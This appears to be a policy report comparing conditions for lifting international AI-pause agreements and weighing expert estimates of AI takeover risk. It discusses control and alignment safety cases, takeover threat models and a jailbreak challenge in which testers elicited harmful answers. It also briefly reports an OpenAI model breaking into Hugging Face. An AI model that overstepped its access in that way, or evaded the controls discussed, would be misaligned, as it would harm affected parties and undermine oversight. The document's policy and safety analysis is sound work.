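Finke surveyed arms-control and environmental treaties from 1922 to 2017 and found none with criteria that would end the whole treaty once met. Their terms are mostly dates, renewals and withdrawal rules. The table gives the terms from the treaty texts and adds two treaties that MIRI cites.

| Treaty | Planned duration | Notice to leave |
|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty | Until the end of 1936, then until a member gave notice | Two years |
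| Outer Space Treaty | No end date | One year |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | 25 years, then extended indefinitely | Three months |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty | Unlimited | Six months |
| Biological Weapons Convention | Unlimited | Three months |
| START I | 15 years, renewable for five at a time | Six months |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Unlimited | 90 days |
| New START | 10 years, plus up to five | Three months |
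| Paris Agreement | No end date | One year, but not in the first three years |
| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons | Unlimited | One year |

Finke gives the Non-Proliferation Treaty's notice period as six months, but Article X requires three. He is also inconsistent about the Washington Naval Treaty, which limited the size of warships. He gives it a minimum duration of around 14 years, then says Japan gave notice at the end of a "24-year period". Japan gave notice in December 1934, and the treaty ended two years later, on the first date its text allowed, after a little over 13 years in force. One member's notice ended the treaty for everyone, so the least satisfied member decided when the limits ended.

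The Iran nuclear deal, which Finke did not survey, came closer to having a relaxation condition. Some restrictions were to lapse once international inspectors concluded that all of Iran's nuclear material was in peaceful use. That was a sensible test, but the restrictions would lapse after eight years even if it was not met. The inspectors never reached that conclusion, and Iran was far over its limits when the eight years ran out in October 2023. The UN restrictions on its missile programme expired anyway, though the European Union kept its own sanctions, which it had been due to lift.

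### What a good condition would do

Finke judges conditions by four criteria. An accurate condition tracks whether the danger has fallen, even when companies try to satisfy it only on paper and others try to keep the limits in place. A verifiable condition leaves no doubt about whether the members have met it. He also asks whether a condition preserves sovereignty, leaving governments enough freedom to change course, and whether it has successful precedents.

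Accuracy and verifiability tend to conflict. Anyone can check whether a date has passed, but it is hard to say exactly when a research field has solved its problem. Finke ranks accuracy first, then sovereignty, verifiability and precedent. The ranking assumes that governments fear AI about as much as they feared nuclear war in the 1960s and that they expect large economic gains from AI.

| Condition for relaxing the limits | Accuracy | Sovereignty | Verifiability | Precedent |
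|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
| Fixed time limit | Low | Medium | High | High |
| Extraordinary events | Low | High | Low | Medium |
| Absence of AI incidents | Medium | Medium | High | Low |
| Global AI project | Medium | Low | High | Low |
| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Conditions specified later | Not rated | High | Not rated | Medium |

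These are one researcher's judgements. In one place they conflict with his own text, which calls the precedent for having no condition low.

### How people could game each condition

If an agreement has no exit condition, ordinary treaty law applies. The members can end the agreement if they all consent. A single member can leave only if the members meant to allow that, if the nature of the treaty implies it, or if circumstances have changed fundamentally. Finke thinks the most likely change of that kind would be a country outside the agreement getting close to overtaking its members. A government that benefits from the limits could refuse to end the agreement long after the danger had passed, and one that wanted to leave could exaggerate a foreign threat.

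If the agreement has a fixed time limit, companies that expect it to expire can spend its last years preparing to speed up AI development when it ends. Everyone with a stake in the outcome also knows when to lobby. Finke still thinks a fixed term could be useful as a stopgap while the members work out something better.

A clause about extraordinary events lets a government leave when it decides that its supreme interests are at stake. Since the government judges this for itself, the clause protects sovereignty well but provides almost no information about the risk from AI. A government can even abuse the notice period. North Korea announced in March 1993 that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty, then suspended the withdrawal one day before it took effect. When it decided to leave in January 2003, it claimed that it owed only one more day's notice. Many members of the treaty still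 do not recognize the withdrawal.

Members could also keep the limits until AI stops causing harm. One database recorded 370 AI incidents in 2025 and attributed 211 of them to malicious actors. Someone who wanted to keep the limits could cause incidents on purpose, and companies that wanted the limits lifted would have a motive to hide their own incidents. Finke's more important objection is that a period without harm under the limits is poor evidence that stronger AI would be safe.

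His medium rating for the accuracy of this condition, the absence of incidents, therefore looks generous. If low, medium and high count as one, two and three points, and the criteria have weights of 4, 3, 2 and 1 in his order of importance, preparedness comes first with 23 points and the absence of incidents second with 21. With a low rating for accuracy, the absence of incidents would score 17 and tie for last place with extraordinary events.

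Another possible condition is the creation of a single global AI project. Companies say they race because a rival would overtake them if they slowed down, and a joint project could set its own balance between safety and progress. But if the condition requires a particular country to take part, that country can keep the limits in force by staying out. The project's members would also still have to write a test for when to advance.

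### Asking the experts

Finke's idea of preparedness covers both safety research and society's ability to cope with more powerful AI. It is the only condition he rates as highly accurate. The members might appoint a council of experts and loosen the limits when the council approves.

The council could estimate the chance of human extinction over, say, the next 25 years, with and without the agreement, and end the agreement once it made little difference to that chance. (Finke's wording mistakenly reverses this.) Governments might not want to be bound by the council's estimate, because they could weigh unemployment against extinction differently from the experts, or be more or less cautious. They would also have good reason to fight over who sat on the council.

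A narrower task would be easier to check. Finke suggests a list of problems, like the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics, that researchers would have to solve before the limits rose. One might be to build an AI whose behaviour mathematicians can prove things about. Another might be to build a capable AI and explain its every output in terms of concepts identified inside it. He adds that each government might have to submit a plan for handling job losses and other disruption.

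Finke does not recommend any particular test, and one of his examples shows why. Testers spent about 3,000 hours trying to make an AI produce harmful answers to ten requests. They often succeeded on some, but no one succeeded on all ten. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people managed all ten within five days. A council that had relaxed the limits after the first round would have relied on a result that wider testing soon overturned.

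### Writing the conditions later

Finke prefers that the members agree on limits now and settle the conditions for lifting them later. He takes the idea of agreeing in stages from the ozone treaties. The Vienna Convention of 1985 committed countries to research but not to cuts, and the Montreal Protocol added binding limits two years later. Finke would put the limits first because AI moves too fast to postpone them.

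His agreement would run for five years, during which the members would set up a new organisation to propose conditions for relaxing it. These conditions would cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. The members themselves would have to accept the conditions, since he expects some governments to find any proposal too lax and others to find it too strict. If they could not agree after five years, they could extend the agreement for two more or let it end.

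The weak point is deadlock. A government that wanted to race could reject every proposal for five years and then refuse the extension. Finke suggests that approval by a chosen group of members might be enough. That would stop a small country from blocking the conditions, but the United States and China would surely both insist on being in the group.

He would also let a member leave on four months' notice if extraordinary events justified it. He has in mind a country outside the agreement that obtains enough chips to match the members' limit and starts building a data centre. The fastest planned schedule for a very large data centre is 12 months, but developers have completed a frontier facility in about four, so members would need to be free of the limits within that time to stay ahead. Four months' notice is fairly short, at the 28th percentile of 86 agreements that an earlier study examined.

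MIRI's draft requires twelve months' notice because the departing country must give up its large chip clusters before it leaves, whereas Finke's proposal would let it keep them. Even so, an open withdrawal is less dangerous than secret cheating. In Gan's model, a follower that resumes work after two years of a joint pause needs 5.74 months to catch up. If it gave four months' notice before resuming, the leader would have almost ten months between the announcement and the follower catching up, and inspectors would not have to discover that work had resumed.

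Finke would drop the withdrawal clause if no outside country could realistically catch up, partly because of the Washington Naval Treaty's relative success. The treaty is weak support for this because, although its members were locked in for more than a decade, some broke the limits anyway and Japan ended it at the first opportunity.

### MIRI's conditions for lifting a halt

MIRI suggests several conditions for ending the halt it proposes. Alignment researchers would need a years-long record of solving the problems in their field, and there would have to be an established consensus that their methods work on superintelligence. The members would also need strong controls on misuse and on the spread of dangerous AI, and a globally monitored project that proceeds cautiously. World leaders might add requirements on unemployment, the concentration of power and international stability.

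Meeting all of these conditions could take a very long time. Suppose each of the four main ones has an 80% chance of being in place within twenty years. If they were independent, the chance of having all four would be 41%. Adding the three extra requirements at the same odds would lower it to 21%. These figures are too pessimistic if progress on one condition helps with others, as it probably would, but each added requirement still gives someone another reason to say no.

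The track record is also harder to interpret than it sounds. During a halt, researchers could build it only from work on existing systems and whatever small models the rules allowed. They might learn enough to predict how a much stronger AI would behave, but nobody could check the prediction before the halt ended. The planned technical body would test new models for unexpected abilities and behaviour, but the results would mostly help it decide when to tighten the limits, and much less when it could safely loosen them.

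The draft's fifteen articles contain none of these conditions. MIRI's report says the conditions "may include" the items above and leaves the details open. In their earlier research agenda, Barnett and Scher likewise ask what a successful end to each of their scenarios would look like, and leave the question for further work.

Under MIRI's articles, the technical body could raise the training limits unless a member of the Executive Council vetoed the change. But the first article bans superintelligence, so building it would require a formal amendment. Amendments would need the consensus of the council, whose only members at first would be the United States and China. Other member countries could recommend changes but would have no vote, even though a mistaken restart could kill their citizens too.

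Yudkowsky and Soares's earlier treaty, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spread this power more widely. Under Article XIV, any member could propose an amendment, and eight of the fifteen council votes could have been enough to loosen a limit over either leading power's objections.

### Safety cases under Plan A

Plan A would lift its ceiling in steps, and developers would have to justify each step with a safety case. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a particular system is safe enough for a particular use. Aviation and nuclear regulators also use them. The burden of proof falls on developers, so regulators do not have to prove that a system is dangerous.

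*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) proposes something similar for a single government-backed project. The project would stop at formal checkpoints and continue only after someone had made an affirmative safety case. A board that included technical experts would have binding authority, and both the leadership and the technical staff could trigger an emergency pause. Such a board would be much harder to set up under Plan A, which spreads these decisions over several companies and governments.

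For the early steps, developers could rely on a control case, an argument that the AI could not do serious harm even if it tried. Regulators can test that claim by attacking the defences. But supporters of Plan A do not expect control to work for superintelligence, so the final step needs an alignment case, which must show that the AI would not want to do harm. Nobody yet knows how to write a convincing one. Survival would ultimately depend on this argument, and regulators' experience with control cases would not give them practice in judging it.

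The plan also has to specify when to stop scaling and start handing work over to AI. Its alignment roadmap targets an AI just capable enough to take over AI research and the continuing safety work. *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* calls the roadmap's reasons for stopping there "pretty fuzzy" and points out that AIs may be far worse at conceptual safety research than at improving AI. If so, an AI good enough for the safety work might speed up AI research enormously, and the pause would begin at a much more dangerous level of capability than planned.

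The plan described in *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* ends with humans handing control to AIs "once we're certain the AIs are fully aligned". Certainty is a demanding standard, and the plan does not specify what evidence would meet it. The AI Futures Project recognizes that people may lower this standard. In some of the failures it imagines, the monitoring works, but regulators defer to companies, or decision makers approve a safety case because they badly want the project to succeed.

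### Does the MIRI agreement have an exit plan?

Supporters of Plan A often say that MIRI has described how to stop AI but not how to start again. A defender of the MIRI agreement replied in an online discussion that the agreement has as much of an exit plan as Plan A, because it sets up an international body that can change the rules. Once researchers produce credible safety cases, that body can judge them, and its members will know far more than anyone writing a plan today. On this view, adding more detail now would only give a false impression of knowledge.

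One supporter of Plan A answered that if the body began approving new development, the world would be back in something like Plan A. His deeper complaint was that MIRI's restrictions would slow the research needed to produce the safety cases. The defender thought this was exaggerated, because a government safety team that needed more compute could ask for it, and the body could commission a data centre if independent researchers confirmed the need.

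The draft lets the technical body authorise larger training runs for safety evaluations. But it would also restrict research that makes general-purpose AI much more capable, and that overlaps with safety research. Training AI on human feedback, for example, began partly as alignment research and became a standard way to make chatbots more useful. Officials who feared making a mistake would probably refuse much of this kind of work.

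So the argument is mostly about the technical route. The defender is right that both plans leave the final judgement to people in the future, but a different part of each is unfinished.

| | MIRI's halt | Plan A |
|---|---|---|
| Technical route | Research on existing AI, with no detailed programme | Control first, then alignment research by expert-level AIs |
| Test | Expert consensus and a track record, with no stated threshold | A safety case for each step, with no stated standard for the last one |
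| Who decides | The United States and China, by consensus | Each government for its own companies, under a shared ceiling |
| In a deadlock | The limits stay | Governments bargain, and may threaten each other |
| If the route fails | The halt continues | The pause continues |

Plan A has the much better technical route. It may not work, for the reasons Soares and others give, but researchers can examine its steps and try some of them now. If it fails, supporters would fall back on making human researchers more intelligent, the route Yudkowsky and Soares already prefer.

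MIRI has the better arrangement for deciding, because requiring a second government's approval makes an unsafe design less likely to get through. Suppose a review wrongly approves an unsafe design one time in ten, and developers can apply again after each refusal. If the errors are independent, an unsafe design has a 65% chance of being approved within ten applications. If two governments must both approve it and they make independent errors, the chance is about 10%. In practice, their experts would read the same papers and share some mistakes, so the second review would help less than this.

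Requiring both governments to approve a design also delays safe ones. If each government independently approved a safe design 70% of the time, both would approve it at the first review only about half the time. A government that was content with the halt, or was using it to hold back a rival, could delay approval much longer by raising new objections, which is the same problem as with whaling. Under Finke's rule, a deadlock instead ends the limits, which favours the government most eager to resume.

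An agreement could combine the better parts of both proposals by keeping the limits in force until the United States and China both approved a change, as MIRI proposes, and giving a new organisation a deadline for publishing a test, as under Finke's plan. It could also require each government to give written reasons for a refusal and to say what evidence would change its mind. A determined government could still block the restart, but it would find it harder to change its conditions unnoticed.

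The organisation could try out its test before anything depended on it. Researchers could train small models, some with known faults, write a safety case for each, and see which ones the reviewers approved. Reviewers who often passed the faulty models would not be ready to judge superintelligence. Even good results would be limited evidence, since a superintelligence might hide its faults much better, but governments would at least know how often their experts were wrong on the easier cases.

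## What experts estimate for survival under regulation

Two people who have worked on plans for slowing AI down have also estimated how much a good plan would reduce the risk. Greenblatt puts the risk of an AI takeover at 7% if governments cooperate closely and at 75% if almost nobody tries to prevent one. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that he puts the risk of total catastrophe under Plan A at roughly 15%. He thinks humans are more likely than not to lose control of AI in a race like the present one. Taken at face value, these estimates imply that good regulation would remove most of the risk, though they cover different events, and both low estimates assume cooperation that governments have so far shown little sign of.

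### Estimates that depend on a policy

Scott Alexander published a longer list of estimates in *My AI Opinions* on Astral Codex Ten, and Gan reports two more estimates from a worked example by the AI Futures Project.

| Source | Condition | Event | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt, October 2025 | Strong international cooperation and ten years for safety work | AI takeover | 7% |
| Greenblatt, October 2025 | Almost no effort to reduce the risk | AI takeover | 75% |
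| Kokotajlo, in 80,000 Hours, July 2026 | Plan A goes ahead | Total catastrophe | About 15% |
| AI Futures Project, in Gan, 2026 | Development at full speed | Catastrophic failure or loss of control | 75% |
| AI Futures Project, in Gan, 2026 | Government limits the risk each company may run | Catastrophic failure or loss of control | About 40% |
| Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten | Companies do only what ordinary business incentives reward | The first AIs that humans could not stop want to eliminate humanity | 50% |
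| Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten | Companies keep up their present safety effort | The first AIs that humans could not stop want to eliminate humanity | 20% |

Greenblatt's risk estimates rise as political will falls, and the time for safety work shrinks from ten years under his Plan A to a few months under Plan C. Under Plan D, company leaders give little support. A small internal team with a limited share of the computing power tries to get useful safety research out of the company's AIs before handing the work over to plausibly safe AIs. Under Plan E, hardly anyone is working on the problem, so the priority is to create the political will for a better plan.

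Greenblatt nevertheless argues that people should mostly try to improve Plans C and D, where the staff and leaders of AI companies matter most. The plan with the lowest risk is not necessarily the best one to work on, because it may be very unlikely to happen.

People might survive a takeover. Greenblatt has guessed elsewhere that a takeover would kill about half of the people then living, with about a 25% chance of human extinction within 300 years. If that 25% chance held under every plan, a 7% risk of takeover would mean a risk of extinction just under 2%, and a 75% risk would mean about 19%. One supporter of a controlled slowdown still counts a takeover that spares humanity as an existential catastrophe.

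Kokotajlo's "total catastrophe" probably covers more than takeover, since his main worries include dictatorship and world war. The eight-point gap between his figure and Greenblatt's may therefore come from a broader definition rather than a disagreement about alignment. He compares going ahead under Plan A to "playing Russian roulette with everyone", but recommends it because he thinks every alternative is worse.

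The AI Futures Project's risk estimates of 75% and 40% cover a shorter stretch of development, the one in Gan's model. It ends at top-expert-level AI and would take 18 months at full speed. In the regulated version, independent assessors estimate each company's risk and the government caps it, which raises the estimated odds of survival from 25% to 60%.

That period ends before superintelligence, so anyone who survived it would still face the transition to superintelligence. If that transition carried a further 20% risk (an invented figure), survival would be 48% with the cap and 20% without it. For the same reason, subtracting Kokotajlo's 15% from the project's 40% doesn't show how much a treaty would add to domestic regulation.

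Alexander's estimates depend more on companies than on governments. He thinks much depends on whether an AI that can solve alignment arrives before one that humans could no longer stop. He estimates a difference of about 20 percentage points between having an excellent alignment team with plenty of computing power and years to work, and having a mediocre team in a hurry. A pause would give companies the time, but they would still need to supply an excellent team and enough computing power.

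Alexander's 20% also leaves out other disasters. If the first unstoppable AIs do not want to eliminate humanity, he estimates a 30% chance that something else permanently ruins humanity's prospects, such as a brutal regime with an obedient superintelligence or a nuclear war on the way to superintelligence. Together, these risks give a 44% chance of a very bad outcome.

Some people expect regulation to make almost no difference to survival. In the AI Futures Project's online discussion, one pessimist gave a 98% chance of extinction or loss of control if AI companies continue much as they do now. If someone found a very efficient way to build superintelligence, the same person would expect a 95% chance of extinction within three years even if only the American and Chinese governments had it. On this view, secrecy would be useful mainly for delaying the discovery.

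### Whether governments will agree

Plan A gives a 5–20% chance that something like it will happen. Kevin Frazier, who interviewed Kokotajlo for Lawfare in August 2026, said that Kokotajlo had raised his estimate from 15% to 18% after an OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face. Kokotajlo had also lowered his estimate for the default, in which companies race as fast as they can, from 30% to 20%.

Only three of the ten points that left the default went to Plan A. The other seven presumably went to the project's other options. In one, the United States slows down by a few months but stays ahead of China. In another, it also slows China down through export controls, sabotage or even military strikes. The third is a full shutdown. The incident seems to have raised Kokotajlo's confidence that governments will act more than his confidence that they will do what he recommends.

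He was also encouraged by a petition from about 1,000 employees of AI companies, who wanted the government to be able to slow AI down and coordinate this with other countries. He told Lawfare that OpenAI and Anthropic had more or less endorsed it. This support is a good sign for domestic regulation, but weaker evidence that China would sign a treaty.

Alexander's estimate in Astral Codex Ten is much higher. He gives a 40% chance that the United States and China agree to a well-designed pause before AI becomes unstoppable. If the United States opened talks immediately, he would give them only a 15% chance of producing a pause that satisfied both countries and most of the AI safety community. His 40% estimate also allows for a more willing American president and for a frightening accident, which he thinks has a 50% chance of happening in time.

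The gap between 40% and 18% may come mostly from different timelines. Alexander's central scenario has AI becoming unstoppable around 2040, which gives governments roughly fifteen years, while Kokotajlo expects AI to advance much faster. If Alexander's 40% reflects a constant chance of agreement each year, the chance of an agreement in the first four years is about 13%, which is within the 5–20% range.

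A post on the blog Bayesian Investor makes a similar guess but gives no number. It argues, with little confidence, that alarming events are increasing at about the rate needed to scare governments into something like Plan A. It draws a historical comparison with the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal to put atomic energy under international control, which the author thinks was not hopelessly far from working. The author also worries about how long the world then took to reach a real nuclear agreement.

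A small chance of a good plan lowers the total risk only modestly. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 15% with Plan A and 60% without it. The 60% is an invented figure standing in for "more likely than not". With an 18% chance of Plan A, the overall risk is 52%. Doubling that chance to 36% would lower the risk to 44%.

### Estimates that do not depend on a policy

Most published estimates of the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe come without a stated assumption about what governments will do. They also cover almost the whole possible range. The AI researcher Roman Yampolskiy puts the chance at 99%, while Yann LeCun, another prominent researcher, considers it effectively zero.

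In *The inaugural Redwood Research podcast*, Buck Shlegeris and Ryan Greenblatt discussed how risk estimates depend on which outcomes are counted. Greenblatt put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI at 35%, and the chance of anything going catastrophically wrong, including such a takeover, at 50%. The additional 15 percentage points cover authoritarian takeovers and similar seizures of power by people. He leaves out cases in which the AI or the people in charge behave fairly reasonably. Shlegeris, who runs Redwood, has separately put the chance of a takeover within ten years at about 35%.

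Greenblatt made both sets of estimates, so they can be compared if his views did not change between the podcast and the article on his five plans. On that assumption, strong international cooperation would cut his estimate of takeover risk from 35% to 7%, a reduction of four-fifths.

Survey questions vary even more. In February 2026, 59 people who were about to attend a summit on existential risk estimated the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. The median was 25%, and answers ranged from 5% to 95%. One respondent put extinction below 10% but thought disempowerment was much more likely, and added that disempowerment would not necessarily make the future bad. Globaia's *Scenarios · takeoff · p(doom)* reports a figure of 10% from a December 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers. That survey set no time limit, so its figure can't be converted into a risk per year.

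Simon Fraser University's *Published p(doom) estimates, grouped by epistemic position* warns against comparing the estimates directly because their conditions, deadlines and definitions of doom differ. A similar table by AI Impacts at least marks which estimates are conditional, which are best guesses, and which are out of date, such as Carlsmith's 2021 figure of 5% for an existential catastrophe by 2070.

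Even if two people define the event and the deadline the same way, an estimate that doesn't specify a policy is an average over everything governments might do. Someone who gives a 40% chance of a pause and a 20% overall risk of catastrophe could think the risk is 8% with a pause and 28% without one, or 18% with a pause and 21% without one. Both pairs average about 20%, but the first is a much stronger argument for a pause.

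Astral Codex Ten is closer to the second. Alexander had settled on a 20% risk before he considered a pause realistic. He notes that a 40% chance of a pause ought to lower his estimate, perhaps to 12%, which would be right if a pause removed all of the risk. He keeps it at 20% because he thinks a pause would help alignment a little but would mostly postpone the danger. He says his true figure is a few points above 20% without a pause and a few points below with the possibility of one.

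He also thinks pauses are more likely in worlds that were safer anyway, because slow progress and early warnings help both diplomacy and alignment. This can make a useless pause look effective. Suppose alignment is equally likely to be easy, with a 10% risk of catastrophe, or hard, with a 60% risk, and that a pause changes neither risk. If governments pause in 60% of the easy worlds and 20% of the hard ones, the risk is about 23% in worlds with a pause and 43% in worlds without one.

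Greenblatt's range from 7% to 75% could partly reflect the same effect, because governments that manage ten years of close cooperation are probably more competent in other ways too. The bias could also be in the opposite direction if governments cooperate only after AI has proved unusually hard to control.

### Combining the factors

The formula from the start of this report keeps these factors apart. The inputs here are invented, apart from the chance of breakdown, which is the middle of Lifland's range. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 10% after a prepared restart and 50% after an early breakdown, and the agreement has a 37.5% chance of breaking down in every five years. If the safety work takes t years and nothing else goes wrong during the pause, then

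survival = 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.625^(t/5)

The last term is the chance that the agreement lasts long enough, multiplied by the 40 points that a prepared restart adds. The first row of the table gives the results.

| Assumption | Work takes 5 years | 10 years | 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs as above | 75% | 66% | 52% |
| Other disasters can happen during the pause | 73% | 63% | 50% |
| Unfinished safety work still helps | 82% | 76% | 63% |

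The second row uses Alexander's guesses about a thirty-year pause. He puts the chance that humanity destroys itself in that time at 5% from engineered diseases, 5% from nuclear weapons and 5% from a general social decline, and calls these "fake numbers". Together they come to about 2.5% for every five years. If the work takes thirty years and the risk without a pause is also 50%, these dangers cancel the whole benefit of the pause. Alexander still thinks a long pause would probably be worthwhile, partly because it might prevent lesser disasters such as dictatorship, and he considers a five-year pause an easy choice.

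The third row again leaves out other disasters and assumes that each year of safety work lowers the risk of restarting AI development by the same amount, from 50% at the beginning to 10% at the end. An agreement that fails after eight of the ten years it needed would then have achieved most of that reduction. This assumption raises the odds of survival in the ten-year case by ten points, about as much as halving the chance of breakdown would. But it is plausible only if partial progress makes a restart safer, and partial progress may not help much if a single unsolved problem could still kill everyone.

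The next table shows what happens to the ten-year case, where survival starts at 66%, when one input changes.

| Input | Starting value | Survival if halved | Survival if doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk after an early breakdown | 50% | 81% | 35% |
| Chance of breakdown every five years | 37.5% | 76% | 53% |
| Years of safety work needed | 10 | 75% | 56% |
| Risk after a prepared restart | 10% | 68% | 62% |

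The risk after an early breakdown matters most, because the agreement breaks down before the work is finished in 61% of cases. The risk after a prepared restart matters least, though it is the one that Greenblatt's 7% and perhaps Kokotajlo's 15% come closest to measuring.

Suppose again that an early breakdown of a pause is exactly as dangerous as never pausing. This danger affects survival more than any other input, and the greater it is, the more a pause helps. If the risk is 25%, a pause raises the chance of survival only from 75% to 81%. If it is 100%, which is close to Yudkowsky and Soares's view of superintelligence built with present methods, a pause raises the chance from 0% to 35%. People who are very pessimistic about a race should therefore want even a fragile agreement.

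That changes if a breakdown is worse than never pausing. Suppose accumulated chips raise the risk after a breakdown to 60%, while the risk without a pause stays at 50%. The chance of survival is still 60% if the work takes ten years, but it falls to 43% if the work takes thirty, which is lower than the 50% chance without a pause.

Putting published estimates into this formula could count the same danger twice. Kokotajlo's 15% may already include the chance that Plan A breaks down, which his project estimates at about 48% over ten years. If it does, the risk after a breakdown is at most 31%, even if Plan A carries no risk while the deal holds. Such a low figure is hard to reconcile with his view that a race would probably end in a loss of control, unless he thinks several years of preparation would make a later race much safer.

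If Kokotajlo's 15% instead assumes that the deal holds, including the chance of a breakdown, with a 50% risk afterward, would raise the total risk under Plan A to about 32%, roughly twice his stated figure. Greenblatt's 7% probably does assume that the plan holds, since it describes one that secures ten years for the work.

### How far to trust the numbers

Nearly all the estimates that depend on a policy come from a few people who know one another's work, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among people working independently would be. Kokotajlo leads the AI Futures Project, which also supplied the 75% and 40% in Gan's model. Alexander wrote some of Plan A, as he explains in Astral Codex Ten, and mostly defers to the project on when powerful AI will arrive.

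The wider surveys have a milder form of this problem. One critic of the February 2026 survey complained that the summit's organisers had chosen guests partly for their shared outlook and had given them memos arguing for it. He thought the guests represented perhaps 30% of the thinking in the field. The organisers accepted that the event selected for concern about existential risk, but replied that many respondents had probably answered before reading the memos.

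People outside these circles can give very different estimates. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, brought together 22 people who disagreed about the danger. The concerned group, all experts in the field, put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%. The sceptical group, mostly people with strong general forecasting records, put it at 0.12%. In a larger forecasting tournament in 2022, the middle 90% of estimates for extinction from AI by 2100 ranged from about one in a million to 37%, excluding seven people who answered zero.

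If the sceptics are right, regulation can raise the odds of survival by at most about an eighth of a percentage point. On Alexander's figures for other disasters, a three-month pause would cancel that gain if superintelligence would otherwise have prevented those disasters. Which group is right therefore matters far more than whether Plan A leaves a risk of 7% or 15%.

Forecasters normally earn trust by being right many times. Kokotajlo has a good record of predicting AI progress, but that record is weak evidence that he can predict treaties or takeovers. His AI forecasts have also shifted, and he told Lawfare that his median had gone from 2027 to 2030 and back to about 2028 since he began writing his previous scenario.

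Nobody has a track record of forecasting human extinction, and most of these forecasts will never be tested. At most one of Greenblatt's five plans will happen, so his estimates for the other four will stay untested. Even the outcome of that one plan will provide very little evidence about whose estimate was better. Someone who put the risk at 7% gave survival a 93% chance, while someone who put it at 75% gave survival a 25% chance. If humanity survives, that would favour the first person by less than four to one, which is much weaker evidence than a few dozen ordinary forecasts would provide.

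Experts' estimates also reflect what they feel comfortable saying. In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander rounds his estimates to 20% because critics object to too much precision, and he admits that he may be attached to a number that sounds neither too high nor too low. Another safety researcher once presented a plan with a 10–20% chance of AI takeover, then called it objectively unacceptable. He explained that he had lost sight of how terrible that risk was, partly because his own estimate used to be far higher.

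These are reasons to treat the figures as summaries of arguments. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, recommends that analysts ask more than how likely a disaster is, so that they have to face the sources of their uncertainty. Here, analysts would ask forecasters for the estimates behind their overall figure as well as the figure itself: the risk if an agreement lasts until the work is done, the risk if it collapses after two, five or ten years, and the chance of each outcome.

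One supporter of Plan A says his group is trying to survey researchers it respects on how the odds of solving alignment change with the number of years available. The survey would fill the largest gap in the published estimates, which mostly compare a very good policy with a very bad one. The results would be more convincing if the group also surveyed the sceptics.
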